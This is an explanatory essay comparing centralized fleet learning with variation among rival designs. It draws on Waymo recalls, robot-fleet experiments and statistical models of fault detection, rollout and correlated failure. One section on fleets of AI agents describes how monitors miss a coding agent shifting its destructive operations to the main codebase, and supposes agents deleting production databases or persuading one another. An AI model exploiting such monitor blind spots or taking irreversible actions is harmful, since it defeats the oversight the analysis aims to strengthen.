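# Centralized fleet learning as an alternative route to error correction

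## What centralized fleet learning is and what it is an alternative to

Centralized fleet learning is a way of correcting errors in machines and software that exist in many copies. One operator gathers experience from all the copies, uses it to find errors, and sends the repair to every copy. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles at times and places where flooding on faster roads was more likely. Sixteen days later, the company was still developing the final remedy, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

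A *fleet* is all the deployed copies of a system, such as the aircraft of one type, the cars that run one driving program, or the running instances of one AI model. Elon Musk popularized the phrase "fleet learning" in 2016 in press releases about Tesla's Autopilot software, according to Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), and other developers of robots and self-driving cars took it up. Unlike the robots in a swarm, which work together on one task in one place, the members of a fleet run the same control program in separate places.

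Centralized fleet learning is an alternative to *variation*, in which several independently run designs are in use at once so that people can keep the better ones and drop the worse. Much of the case for variation is in two essays by economists, from 1945 and 1950.

### Correction by variation

The claim is that a population can rid itself of errors that none of its members understands, if it makes many independent trials and has some way to drop the bad ones. Alchian (1950) argued this for business firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Under uncertainty, he argued, every action has a spread of possible outcomes, so no firm can know which action will turn out best. He was responding to economists who assumed that firms choose the most profitable action. In his account, profitable firms survive and firms that lose money disappear, whether their results came from reasoning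 or luck.

In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the petrol moves to another road, a different group starts moving again, although no traveller has changed course. The process requires only a varied set of travellers who are willing to take the risk.

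Alchian then reintroduced purposeful behavior. Real firms imitate success and experiment, but he doubted that one firm could find the best course by trial and error. To do so, the firm must be able to class each trial as a success or a failure, and every step toward the best position must be an improvement. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. Formal models of search have since made this difficulty precise. In a changing environment the firm also loses its basis for comparison, because earlier results came about under different conditions. Alchian concluded that the economy discovers success through a "blanketing shotgun process", not through a converging search by the individual firm. Anyone who defends centralized fleet learning has to answer this objection, because a fleet operator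 is an individual firm attempting such a search.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gave a different reason for leaving decisions dispersed. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week. Hayek argued that such knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together items whose differences may matter for the decision. Prices give people on the spot enough information to adjust. When tin becomes scarce, its users economize, though few of them learn whether a new use or a lost source of supply caused the shortage.

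Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, and that the choice between central and dispersed planning depends on which makes fuller use of existing knowledge. This concession bears directly on fleets, because which kind of planning does so is a question of fact, and the answer can change when instruments change.

Neither economist wrote about faults in machines, and either argument can apply without the other. An operator might overcome Hayek's difficulty by recording everything that happens to every copy, but still face Alchian's because it has tried only one design.

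### The case for one operator

"When one car learns something, they all learn it," Musk told reporters at a launch event covered in Fortune's *How Tesla Autopilot Learns* (2015). He described each driver who used the system as an expert trainer for it. Waymo has made the same claim about its taxis, comparing an update to a driving lesson that one car takes and the whole fleet benefits from. Both companies were promoting a product, but the reasoning behind the slogan is serious.

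A rare failure may never happen to a small operator, or may happen once and look like bad luck. An operator who sees every deployment sees the failure sooner and can compare the second instance with the first. The operator then sends the repair to copies that have never encountered the condition. In a market, the lesson of a failure spreads through imitation or the exit of the firm that failed, and until then the fault stays in use elsewhere. Selection also draws little information from each case, because long survival can be pure luck. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair plays until the early winner is back to even. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs are still playing.

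A fleet also restores the comparison that Alchian thought a changing environment destroys. Old and new software versions can drive in the same city in the same week, so one firm can run many trials side by side. *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) describes automated monitors that compare safety measures in updated and non-updated vehicles and halt the update if the gap is significant. Sensor logs also address part of Hayek's objection because they preserve particulars that statistics would average away, though somebody must still notice which particulars matter.

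In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared policy (the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements) on 16 two-armed robots. The policy reached an average success rate of 95% across eight tasks, from restocking groceries to brewing tea. The researchers used a fleet because any one robot meets only a small portion of the situations in which people will use such machines.

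*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested fleets of different sizes. In the longest task, a robot packs a phone, its case, charger, cable and manual into a box, which takes two to three minutes. The policy succeeded in 79.2% of trials before the robots began to pool their own experience. Training with eight robots lowered the success rate. Training with 16 raised it to 86.7%, and training with 96 raised it to 98.3%, over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots also supplied roughly six times as much experience as 16, and the effect of having more robots can't be separated from the effect of having more data. The experiments are good evidence that pooling improves a design, but they didn't compare the shared policy with several independently developed ones, so they don't show whether developing rival designs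 would have produced a better one.

The argument is more tentative in discussions of AI safety. If nearly all AI systems descend from a few base models, a problem in one base model can carry over into everything built on it, but having few developers may also make the technology easier to control, and the two effects might roughly cancel. The standard reply comes from distributed computing, where engineers expect every component to fail eventually and protect the whole with redundancy. Redundancy helps only if the components do not fail together. A *shared fault* is a fault present in every copy, and it can make many copies fail under the same condition. Different systems can have a milder version of the problem, *correlated errors*, when they go wrong on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Saying that a system is easy to control is also a weaker claim than saying that it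 is easy to correct, because a government or a company can control a system whose faults it has not found.

### The correction loop

The *correction loop* is the series of steps for fixing an error: observe, detect, diagnose, repair, test, roll out, and check that the repair worked. A single operator gains an advantage over many operators only if it can complete every step.

To observe the copies, the operator needs records from them, the right to collect those records, and certainty about which copy and version produced each one. It is easy to get the source of a record wrong. In the 96-robot experiments, when a robot's control process crashed, an action computed for the old process could arrive after a new one had started. The training program would then learn from mismatched observations and actions, and no error message would appear. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes the fix,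 which was to attach the identity of the process to everything that might outlive it.

Detecting harm requires a signal that distinguishes it from normal operation. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) finds that data flywheels, in which use produces data and the data improves the system, have worked best where success is easy to detect. Early large-scale data collection on real robots concentrated on grasping because a robot's own sensors show whether it is holding the object. Driving offers few signals as clear. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a set of models, the "Critic", that find problematic scenes in driving logs. Harmful behaviour that the operator does not measure, or does not regard as an error, is an *unrecognized error*, and the loop never starts for it, however many cars send data.

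Diagnosis links the failure to a condition or a component. According to Bhattacharjee and Shi, self-driving prototypes may run on more than 250 million lines of code. The parts affect one another in ways that no specification records. A new pedestrian classifier, for example, might alter the timing of messages to the planning software and change the car's path. Large bundled releases make such regressions harder to isolate, so Bhattacharjee and Shi prefer frequent small ones. An operator also needs to know exactly which combination of code, maps, calibration and hardware each vehicle had.

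The repair may be new code, a retrained model, a changed map or a limit on where the system operates. Human attention is often the scarce resource. In interactive fleet learning, as Robohub describes it, remote operators take over a robot when its policy is unreliable, and the shared policy learns from what they did. One person may serve ten or more robots. When the phone-packing researchers trained on human corrections alone, success stopped improving on two tasks and fell on a third as the fleet grew. They suggest this happened because people could no longer monitor so many robots, but they did not test that explanation.

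Before releasing the repair, the operator needs to predict what it will do elsewhere. Engineers can run recorded sensor data through the new software, but Waymo (2026) calls this insufficient because the traffic in a recording does not react when the car brakes or swerves. The company relies on closed-loop simulation, in which the other road users respond. New software can also run in "shadow mode", computing decisions on real vehicles without controlling them. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria and a governance structure for deciding whether the software is good enough to release.

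A *staged rollout* sends the update first to a small part of the fleet and widens it if nothing goes wrong. A *rollback* returns the fleet to an earlier version. The operator needs a reliable link to each copy, a moment when installation is safe (a parked car with enough charge) and a stored copy of the old software. In road transport, the update may also complete a *recall*, a formal safety-defect action that the manufacturer files with a regulator. More frequent updates do not always improve performance. In the phone-packing task, the researchers sent the updated policy to the robots every 100, 500 or 1,500 training steps. Success was highest at 500 steps (86.7%), compared with 75.0% at 100 and 80.0% at 1,500.

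To check the repair, the operator needs the original condition to recur or a faithful reconstruction of it. After very heavy fog caused trouble in one San Francisco neighbourhood, Waymo evaluated the same scene with a newer release and found that the software could get through. This was the company's own check of one known event. A restriction on use is harder to judge because it prevents the encounters that would show whether the fault remains. It also interrupts service. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo was still suspending rides for Bay Area flooding in November 2026.

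### Three things that "centralized" can mean

"Centralized" can refer to three arrangements that need not occur together. *Pooled observation* means someone collects incident data from all deployments, whoever owns them. *Shared design* means all copies run the same design or software and so have the same faults. *Single authority* means one body decides what counts as an error and which repair to make.

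| | Pooled observation | Shared design | Single authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline system | Yes, across companies | Only within an aircraft type | Largely: regulators can order repairs, airlines carry them out |
| Robotaxi company | Yes | Yes, apart from hardware generations | Yes, under a regulator |
| Carmaker with private owners | Partly: what customers' cars transmit | Yes, within a model and software version | Partly: the maker writes the repair, owners may delay it |
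| AI provider running models on its own servers | Yes, within privacy and retention limits | Yes, within a model version | Yes |
| Publisher of open-weight models | No | Yes at release, less as users modify their copies | No |

An open-weight model is one whose numerical parameters anybody can download and run. Its publisher can correct the next release but cannot see or replace most of the copies already in use. Those copies start with the same faults and receive no common repair, though users can make their own repairs, which creates some variation. A robotaxi company, by contrast, has all three arrangements and can send a correction to its whole fleet in a day.

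Centralized fleet learning combines pooled observation, shared design and a single authority. The airline system matters most for the argument because it pools observations without a shared design. Rival manufacturers build different aircraft and airlines compete, but companies still share incident reports. Pooled observation helps find rare errors sooner, while the danger that everything fails at once comes mainly from shared design. A single authority speeds repair, but if it is wrong about what counts as an error, its mistake spreads as widely as possible. A comparison of "centralized" and "competitive" correction that doesn't say which of these arrangements it varies will tend to credit one with the effects of another.

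### How a repair can work without full understanding

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its flood filing. It could still impose the restriction, because it only needed to know that the cars behaved wrongly in flood water on faster roads and that weather data and maps could identify the risk in advance. It didn't need to know why the software slowed the car without stopping it. A rollback requires even less knowledge. If the old version is sound, it is enough to know that the trouble began with the last update.

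Training can also work without an explanation of each failure. In the phone-packing experiments, people marked every attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene, but they did not have to work out why, for example, the charger had slipped. For each failure, the algorithm took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end, searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar-looking stretches, and trained more often on the actions in those stretches.

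The approximate location of the failure did matter. The policy started with a success rate of 79.2%. With 16 robots, the full method raised this to 86.7%, but it fell to 64.2% when the search was switched off and training drew evenly on the pool of successes. Pooled experience alone therefore made the robots worse.

Diagnosis still requires a standard for what counts as failure, a way to group related incidents, and enough knowledge of the condition to recognize it next time. The operator must also know what else the repair will affect. The cause becomes important when the operator wants to lift a restriction, or when the same fault could appear in circumstances that look nothing like the original ones. For example, a rule about flood risk would not help a car that misjudged a collapsed road surface on a dry day.

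Alchian's requirement that each trial be classifiable as success or failure applies to both methods, but they differ most in who does the classifying. In a market, customers' choices and the resulting losses determine which trials failed, and a firm cannot overrule that result for long. In a fleet, the operator classifies trials through its labels, log filters and acceptance criteria, so an operator with the wrong standard will train every copy towards the error. Variation among firms can remove a harmful design that no firm has recognized as harmful, as long as the harm costs its maker money. A harm that buyers do not notice, or that falls on third parties, can persist in a market, just as it can go unrecorded in the operator's logs.

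## The arithmetic of finding a fault and of spreading one

A short formula shows how much sooner an operator who sees every deployment should find a rare fault. Suppose that a fault causes r harmful events per mile, that the fleet drives M miles a week, and that engineers need k events before they recognize a pattern. The fleet then has rM events a week on average, and the expected wait for the k-th event, in weeks, is

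k / (rM)

The formula assumes that r stays constant and that events are independent, so one car's accident makes another car's no more or less likely.

If a fault causes one event per 5 million miles, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week will have an average of 0.4 events a week. If engineers need three events to find the fault, they will wait an average of 7.5 weeks, during which the fleet drives 15 million miles. The wait varies by chance, but nine times in ten it lasts between 2 and 16 weeks. The weekly mileage is NHTSA's figure for Waymo's robotaxis in late 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The fault rate and the three events are illustrative, as are the firms, repair times and probabilities in the calculations below, except where they come from a named source.

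The same traffic could instead be divided among ten firms that each drive 200,000 miles a week. If all ten have the fault and share no information, each firm waits 75 weeks on average for its third event, which makes 30 events in all. The wait varies widely by chance. On average, the quickest firm reaches its third event after about 24 weeks, and the slowest after almost three years.

The single operator also needs three events to recognize the fault, so concentration does not make recognition easier. It reduces the total work because engineers find the fault once instead of ten times.

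NHTSA has reasoned from mileage in a similar way. After reports that Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses, the agency thought other such incidents had very probably happened already, partly because the fleet had passed 100 million miles and was adding 2 million a week.

### Sharing reports

If the ten firms have the same fault and pool their reports, the pool receives 0.4 events a week and the third event arrives after 7.5 weeks, as it does for the single operator. In the formula, M is the mileage of all the designs that have the fault and whose incidents reach the same analysts, regardless of who owns the cars. If only three of the ten firms have the fault, the third event arrives after 25 weeks.

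Even a much weaker form of sharing helps, in which the firms keep their reports to themselves but the first to recognize the fault warns the others. The average wait then falls from 75 weeks to about 24, and the ten firms have about 10 events in total instead of 30. A public recall notice could serve as the warning, provided the other firms read it and can tell that their own cars have the fault.

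Pooling helps far less if each firm has a different fault. The pool still receives 0.4 reports a week, but they are split among ten faults, at 0.04 each. Each firm again needs 75 weeks to find its fault, and the total returns to 30 events. Reports from the other nine firms still help. If their cars pass the same junction without trouble, the tenth firm should suspect its software before it suspects the junction. But unrelated reports can also mislead, since three different faults that happen to appear in the same month may look like one.

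A disadvantage of variation is that it leaves more faults to find, even with cooperation. If each design has one fault, ten designs have ten faults to find, while a shared design has one. Variation may still be worthwhile if the designs differ in quality and customers or regulators drop the worst, but the formula doesn't include that benefit.

### Events that nobody recognizes

In practice, r includes only the events that the operator recognizes. If the operator of a Waymo-sized fleet recognized only one in ten events from its logs, the wait would again be 75 weeks, and 30 events would have occurred by the time it noticed the third. An operator that sees the whole fleet but recognizes a tenth of the harmful events is therefore no faster than a small firm that sees a tenth of the fleet and recognizes every harmful event in it.

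There is a case for having several independent observers even when there is only one design. In the school-bus case, part of the count came from outside the company. NPR reported that the Austin school district had documented 19 instances of Waymo vehicles illegally passing its buses.

Adding more monitors of the same kind does little to help find a fault. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, analyse this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* for fleets of AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out actions such as changing code or moving money. They describe the paper as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative. In one example, the monitors count a coding agent's destructive operations but do not record their targets. If the agent moves from a scratch copy of the code to the main one and continues at the same rate, the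 monitors do not detect the change. Another counter would miss it too, so somebody has to record the targets.

They also treat the milder case, in which monitors err together only part of the time. If each monitor's reading has noise of variance σ², and the noise of any two monitors has correlation ρ, the average of N readings has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With a correlation of 0.3 between monitors, for example, using five cuts the variance to 44% of a single monitor's, and using an unlimited number would cut it only to 30%. A fifth monitor that reads the same log as the other four adds almost nothing, because a corrupted log distorts the results of all five.

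### Harm during the repair

If the fleet keeps driving during the L weeks it takes to repair a recognized fault, the fault causes another rML events. With an eight-week repair, the single operator has 3.2 events on top of the three that revealed the fault, or 6.2 in total. Ten firms that each take eight weeks also have 3.2 events between them during their repairs, since together they drive the same number of miles.

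| Arrangement (all illustrative) | Average wait | Events before recognition | Events during 8-week repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 7.5 weeks | 3 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Ten firms, same fault, pooled reports | 7.5 weeks | 3 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Ten firms, same fault, first finder warns the rest | about 24 weeks | 9.7 | 3.2 | 12.9 |
| Ten firms, same fault, nothing shared | 75 weeks each | 30 | 3.2 | 33.2 |
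| Ten firms, different faults, pooled reports | 75 weeks each | 30 | 3.2 | 33.2 |

The single operator's tenfold advantage in detection shrinks to about fivefold once the table includes the repair, and would shrink further if the repair took longer. As a fleet grows, a larger share of the events occurs during the repair. At 20 million miles a week, the operator has its three events within about five days, but 32 more occur during an eight-week repair. Whenever the repair takes longer than detection, most of the harm comes after the operator knows about the fault, and better detection can do little to reduce it.

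An interim restriction is the obvious remedy. If a rule like Waymo's flood restriction prevented nine events in ten while engineers worked on the software, the eight weeks would cost 0.32 events instead of 3.2. (Actual repair times for vehicles vary widely, and the eight weeks stand for no particular case.)

### What a clean record shows

After the repair, the operator has to judge how long a record without further events must be before it means much. Statisticians have a quick method called the *rule of three*. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so n trials without an event rule out, with 95% confidence, any probability above 3/n, but not smaller ones. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form of the bound,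 −ln(α)/n, where α is the accepted risk of error. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The rule comes from medicine, where a trial may end without a single case of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and advises readers to also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, show how little a trial with no cases can rule out. Suppose 6,000 patients take a drug for six months and none has liver failure. That is 3,000 person-years, so the upper limit on the risk is 1 in 1,000 per year. If liver failure normally strikes 1 person in 100,000 per year, the trial has ruled out only risks more than 100 times the normal one.

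*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The report estimates that this would take 100 test cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would need about two years and eight months. Injuries are far more frequent, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so that fleet could meet the same standard for injuries by driving for two weeks without one.

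Estimating a death rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the count. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 85 years for the fleet in the example. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before their release. A commercial fleet has made the mileage less unrealistic than it looked in 2016, but the calculation assumes that the car doesn't change. A company that replaces its software every few weeks has to argue that miles driven with the old version are still evidence about the new one.

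By this rule, the fleet must drive 15 million clean miles to show that the repair in the worked example has brought the event rate below its old level of 1 per 5 million miles. That takes the whole fleet 7.5 weeks, the same as the wait for detection, but only because engineers happened to need three events to detect the fault. Showing that the repair has removed at least nine-tenths of the problem takes 150 million clean miles, or 75 weeks.

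Pooling helps less with testing repairs than it did with detecting faults. Ten firms with the same fault can recognize it together, but if each writes a different repair, each has to test it on its own 200,000 miles a week and would need 75 weeks to cover 15 million miles. A single repair installed across the whole fleet can be tested in a tenth of that time, though a repair that makes matters worse would also affect every vehicle.

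The bound 3/n applies to one kind of event, named in advance. An operator usually wants to exclude many kinds at once, including some that nobody has ever seen. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* uses the example of a New Zealand study of cancer in small population groups, which distinguished 75 types of cancer but observed only 37. The simplest correction divides the accepted error among all the types. For 100 kinds of accident, this raises the bound from 3/n to about 7.6/n, so the fleet needs about two and a half times the mileage to reach the same bound. The same paper proposes a less wasteful method that builds intervals only for the unobserved types. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) bounds the probability of the most likely unseen type, which helps in deciding when to stop collecting data.

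### Staged rollout and rare faults

A staged rollout is supposed to keep a bad update from reaching the whole fleet. Suppose the operator sends new software to 5% of the fleet for a week, and those cars drive 100,000 miles. If the update contains a fault that causes one event per 5 million miles, the expected number of events is 0.02, and there is a 98% chance that none occur. For a 95% chance of at least one event, the cars would have to drive about 15 million miles, which would take nearly three years at this pace.

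Adding more stages helps only slightly. If the operator runs the update on 5%, 20% and then 50% of the fleet for a week each, the updated cars drive 1.5 million miles before the full release, and the fault still has a 74% chance of going undetected.

The same test works well against common faults. Running an update on 5% of the fleet for a week has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that causes an event about every 33,000 miles. The fault would cause about three events in that week, compared with about 60 if the whole fleet had received the update. Staged rollout therefore protects a fleet from plainly bad updates. But a fault that occurs once in millions of miles will usually pass through every stage undetected and appear only after the whole fleet has the update.

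The operator can get more out of the small stage by sending the updated cars to the places where trouble is most likely, or by watching for milder events that precede the harmful ones. If hard braking of a certain kind happens 100 times for every collision, the 100,000 miles should contain two instances of it, and the chance of seeing at least one is 86%. But the operator has to know which mild events are linked to the fault, which is difficult when nobody has seen the fault yet. Simulation has a similar limit, because engineers can only simulate a condition they have thought of or found in a log.

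### One design or ten

So far each event has harmed only one car. Now suppose a trigger, such as an unusual storm or an error in a date calculation, has probability q of disabling every copy of any given design at once. If the whole fleet uses one design, it loses every car with probability q and otherwise loses none. The average share of the fleet lost is q, and the variance is q(1 − q).

If a fleet is split equally among ten designs that fail independently, the average share lost is still q, as with a single design. The variance falls to q(1 − q)/10, because the average of ten independent quantities with the same variance has a tenth of that variance.

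If q is 5%, one in 20 triggers stops every car in a fleet with a single design. With ten designs, failures are more common, since 40% of triggers stop at least some cars, but only about one in 16,000 stops half the fleet or more.

Whether they are better off depends on how harm grows with the size of the loss. If losing 100 cars is ten times as bad as losing ten, only the average matters and the single design is no worse. Variance matters when harm is convex, meaning that it grows faster than the loss, usually because substitutes run out. Suppose buses and other taxis can replace up to a fifth of the fleet, so that only losses beyond that do harm. With one design, an average of 4% of the fleet's service then goes unreplaced per trigger. With ten designs, the average is about 0.13%, some thirty times less. If there is no substitute, as in a hospital that has dismissed the staff who used to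 do the work, a total failure may cause deaths that ten partial failures would not.

One design can also do better than ten. Some costs, such as an investigation or a new safety filing, come with every failure regardless of its size, and ten designs average half a failure per trigger, compared with a twentieth for one. Ten designs are also clearly worse if a service needs all of them working at once.

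The tenfold reduction in variance also requires the designs to fail independently. If the failures of any two designs have correlation ρ, the variance is q(1 − q)(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10), the same expression as for the monitors. A correlation of 0.3 leaves 37% of the original variance instead of 10%, and adding more designs cannot bring it below 30%. Experiments are needed to determine how independently real designs fail.

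A sudden common failure also removes the operator's advantage in detection, which depended on engineers learning of a fault from a few accidents and repairing the other cars in time. If the first event stops the entire fleet, no working cars remain to be repaired in advance. With ten designs, the first event stops a tenth of the cars, and the other nine operators can check their own for the same weakness. Variation can therefore give better warning of some faults, even though it is much slower at revealing faults that strike one car at a time.

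### Fleets that share one AI model

Nagaraj and Lee develop the common-failure argument for AI agents built on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products run on. In their basic theorem, each agent's harm has two parts. One is a common shock, which occurs with probability p and adds harm of size S to each agent on average. The other is private bad luck with average μ, independent from agent to agent. They measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average outcome over the worst cases, here the worst 5%. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm approaches

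Sp/0.05 + μ

while the ordinary average is only Sp + μ.

With their illustrative values (S = 1, p = 3%, μ = 0.15), the two results are 0.75 and 0.18. In a very large fleet private bad luck averages out, so the worst 5% of cases consist of the 3% with the shock and 2% without it. Three-fifths of the worst cases therefore include the shock, which gives 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Their simulation with 2,048 agents produced 0.752. Without the common shock, the figure falls towards 0.15 as the fleet grows. A larger fleet therefore protects against private bad luck but not against the shock. The derivation requires p to be no larger than the tail it averages over, here 5%.

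They conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single foundation model before trouble starts, and that watching for trouble afterwards cannot remove this risk. The theorem does not fully support this, because it treats p as fixed and nobody in the model learns. The claim for centralized fleet learning is that one operator can lower p by finding and repairing faults before a shock exposes them. If repairs cut p from 3% to 0.3%, the excess of the tail over the average would fall from 0.57 to 0.057. The theorem shows that adding copies will not achieve this, but it leaves open whether one well-informed operator would.

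Their result on irreversible harm is harder to answer. They suppose that a shock leads exposed agents to take an action nobody can undo, such as deleting a production database, and that checks operate only after the action. Better checks then don't reduce the tail risk. The only ways to reduce it are to make the agents unable to take the action or to expose fewer agents. With their illustrative values, the tail risk is 0.304 when the whole fleet is exposed, and their formula gives about 0.025 when 5% is exposed. They describe staged rollout as a way to reduce the exposed share. It does so while the stage lasts, but the risk returns as the update reaches the other 95%. They concede that the result weakens if a reviewer can sometimes block the action in time.

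The cascade theorem concerns failures that spread from one agent to another, for instance through shared passwords. Let an agent have c links on average, and let each link pass on a failure with probability t. The product β = ct is the *branching ratio*, the average number of agents that one failed agent infects. The behaviour changes sharply at β = 1. Below it, an outbreak stops after a few agents however large the fleet is. Above it, an outbreak has a positive chance of reaching a fixed share s of the whole fleet, given by

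s = 1 − e^(−βs)

At β = 2 that share is about 80%. If the operator divides the fleet into isolated segments, a single outbreak stays in the segment where it starts. It then reaches 40% of the fleet with 2 segments and 5% with 16. An attacker who can start an outbreak in every segment still reaches about 80% of the fleet.

Nagaraj and Lee assume that links are random, that each transmits independently and that the fleet is very large. They expect the sharp change to occur in other networks too, though not at exactly the same point. The theorem also requires links that failure can spread along. In their example of medical triage assistants, the agents barely affect one another, and the common shock is the greater danger. Robotaxis that run the same software are probably closer to the triage assistants. Variation helps against cascades because an exploit written for one model may fail on another,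 which lowers t.

But running different models is not always enough, because agents that read each other's messages can also persuade each other. If the technical links give a branching ratio of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet, even though an inspection of the technical links would have found nothing wrong. The two numbers can be added only if an agent persuaded into a harmful act then spreads the failure by both routes. Otherwise an outbreak can spread widely only if one of the two numbers exceeds 1 by itself, and this fleet would be safe.

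In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, the agents share no software and suffer no common shock, but each copies its peers, and does so more under stress. In a fleet of unlimited size, with copying at 0.1 in normal times and 0.6 under stress, the average harm is 0.173 and the average over the worst 5% is 0.292. Nagaraj and Lee call the increase in copying under stress a conjecture, since no experiment has tested it. They cite a 2025 trading experiment by Hansen and Lee in which unprompted language models copied others less than human professionals did. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans.

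The most important number here is p, the chance of a common shock, and it is also the hardest to estimate. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an operator may have seen one fleet-wide failure in its history, or none. If an operator has gone ten years without one, and each year is treated as an independent trial, there are too few trials for the rule of three, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26% a year. Adding cars would not lower that limit. An operator whose fleet drives ten times the miles learns ten times faster about faults that strike one car at a time, but a common shock affects the whole fleet at once, so the operator still gets one trial a year.

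## What models of search say one decision-maker will miss

Finding a fault quickly helps only if somebody picks a repair that works. Engineers may reject a good proposal, accept one that makes things worse, or stop looking once they have something good enough. They may also not count the harm as an error at all. Economists and philosophers have modelled several of these failures, mostly for firms or scientists, and some of the models compare one decision-maker with many.

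### Screening good repairs from bad ones

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organizing people who make mistakes. In a *hierarchy*, a proposal goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher bureau approve it. In a *polyarchy*, two firms judge proposals separately, and a proposal that one firm rejects goes to the other.

If one screener accepts a proposal with probability p, two in series accept it with probability p², and two in parallel with probability p(2 − p). Suppose each screener accepts 70% of good repairs and 30% of bad ones.

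| Arrangement | Good repairs accepted | Bad repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One screener | 70% | 30% |
| Two in series | 49% | 9% |
| Two in parallel | 91% | 51% |

An operator that sends every repair through an engineering review and then a safety board will stop nearly all the bad repairs but also reject half of the good ones. Two independent firms will miss few good repairs but accept half of the bad ones.

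The two arrangements differ only on proposals that split the screeners. Let a be the share of proposals that are good, g the gain from a good one, b the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ the chances that a screener accepts a good or a bad one. The parallel arrangement does better when

a g p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a) b p₂(1 − p₂)

With 0.7 and 0.3, the p terms on the two sides are equal, so the two arrangements tie if good and bad repairs are equally common and equally important. If three in four proposed repairs are bad, with gains and losses of one unit each, the series arrangement gains an average of 0.055 units per proposal and the parallel one loses 0.155.

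This apparently strong case for central review of safety repairs depends on holding the screeners' standards fixed. Sah and Stiglitz also let screeners choose how strict to be. A firm in a polyarchy sets a higher standard, because nobody will recheck what it accepts and some of the proposals it sees have already failed elsewhere. In their worked case, the polyarchy then does better whenever fewer than half of the proposals are good. If three in four proposals are bad and screeners are as discriminating as before, each firm would accept 40% of good repairs and no bad ones, so together they would accept 64% of the good ones. The best hierarchy would accept only 40%, because a second strict bureau could only reject more good repairs. The polyarchy now gains 0.16 units per proposal and the hierarchy 0.10, which reverses the earlier ranking.

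The reversal depends on the assumption that a strict enough standard blocks every bad proposal. That assumption fails for a repair with a rare side effect that no practical test would reveal. The model also ends when somebody accepts the proposal, which leaves out rollback. In practice, easy rollback reduces b, so an operator that can undo its mistakes can accept more proposals.

### Several designs under one buyer

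Screening models take the list of proposals as given, but somebody also has to decide how many designs to develop before anyone knows which will work. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied this decision for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation. He favoured parallel projects when the technical advance is large, when nobody can say which approach is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

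Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells the numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article. A fighter prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good, which means it needs another $50 million and 20 months, or poor, which means it needs another $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. The Air Force picks a good design if it has one and otherwise finishes a poor one.

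| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Two prototypes are cheaper and quicker than one, because the second often saves the buyer from finishing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three are best. Scherer objects that Nelson left out the last row of the table, in which the buyer tries prototypes one at a time and stops at the first good one. This costs less than any parallel plan but takes longer. He also found that the case for working in sequence is stronger when each project teaches engineers something useful for the next. That is usually true of software, where the second attempt at a repair starts from the logs of the first. But delay is more harmful when a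 fault injures people while the work goes on, and this favours parallel attempts.

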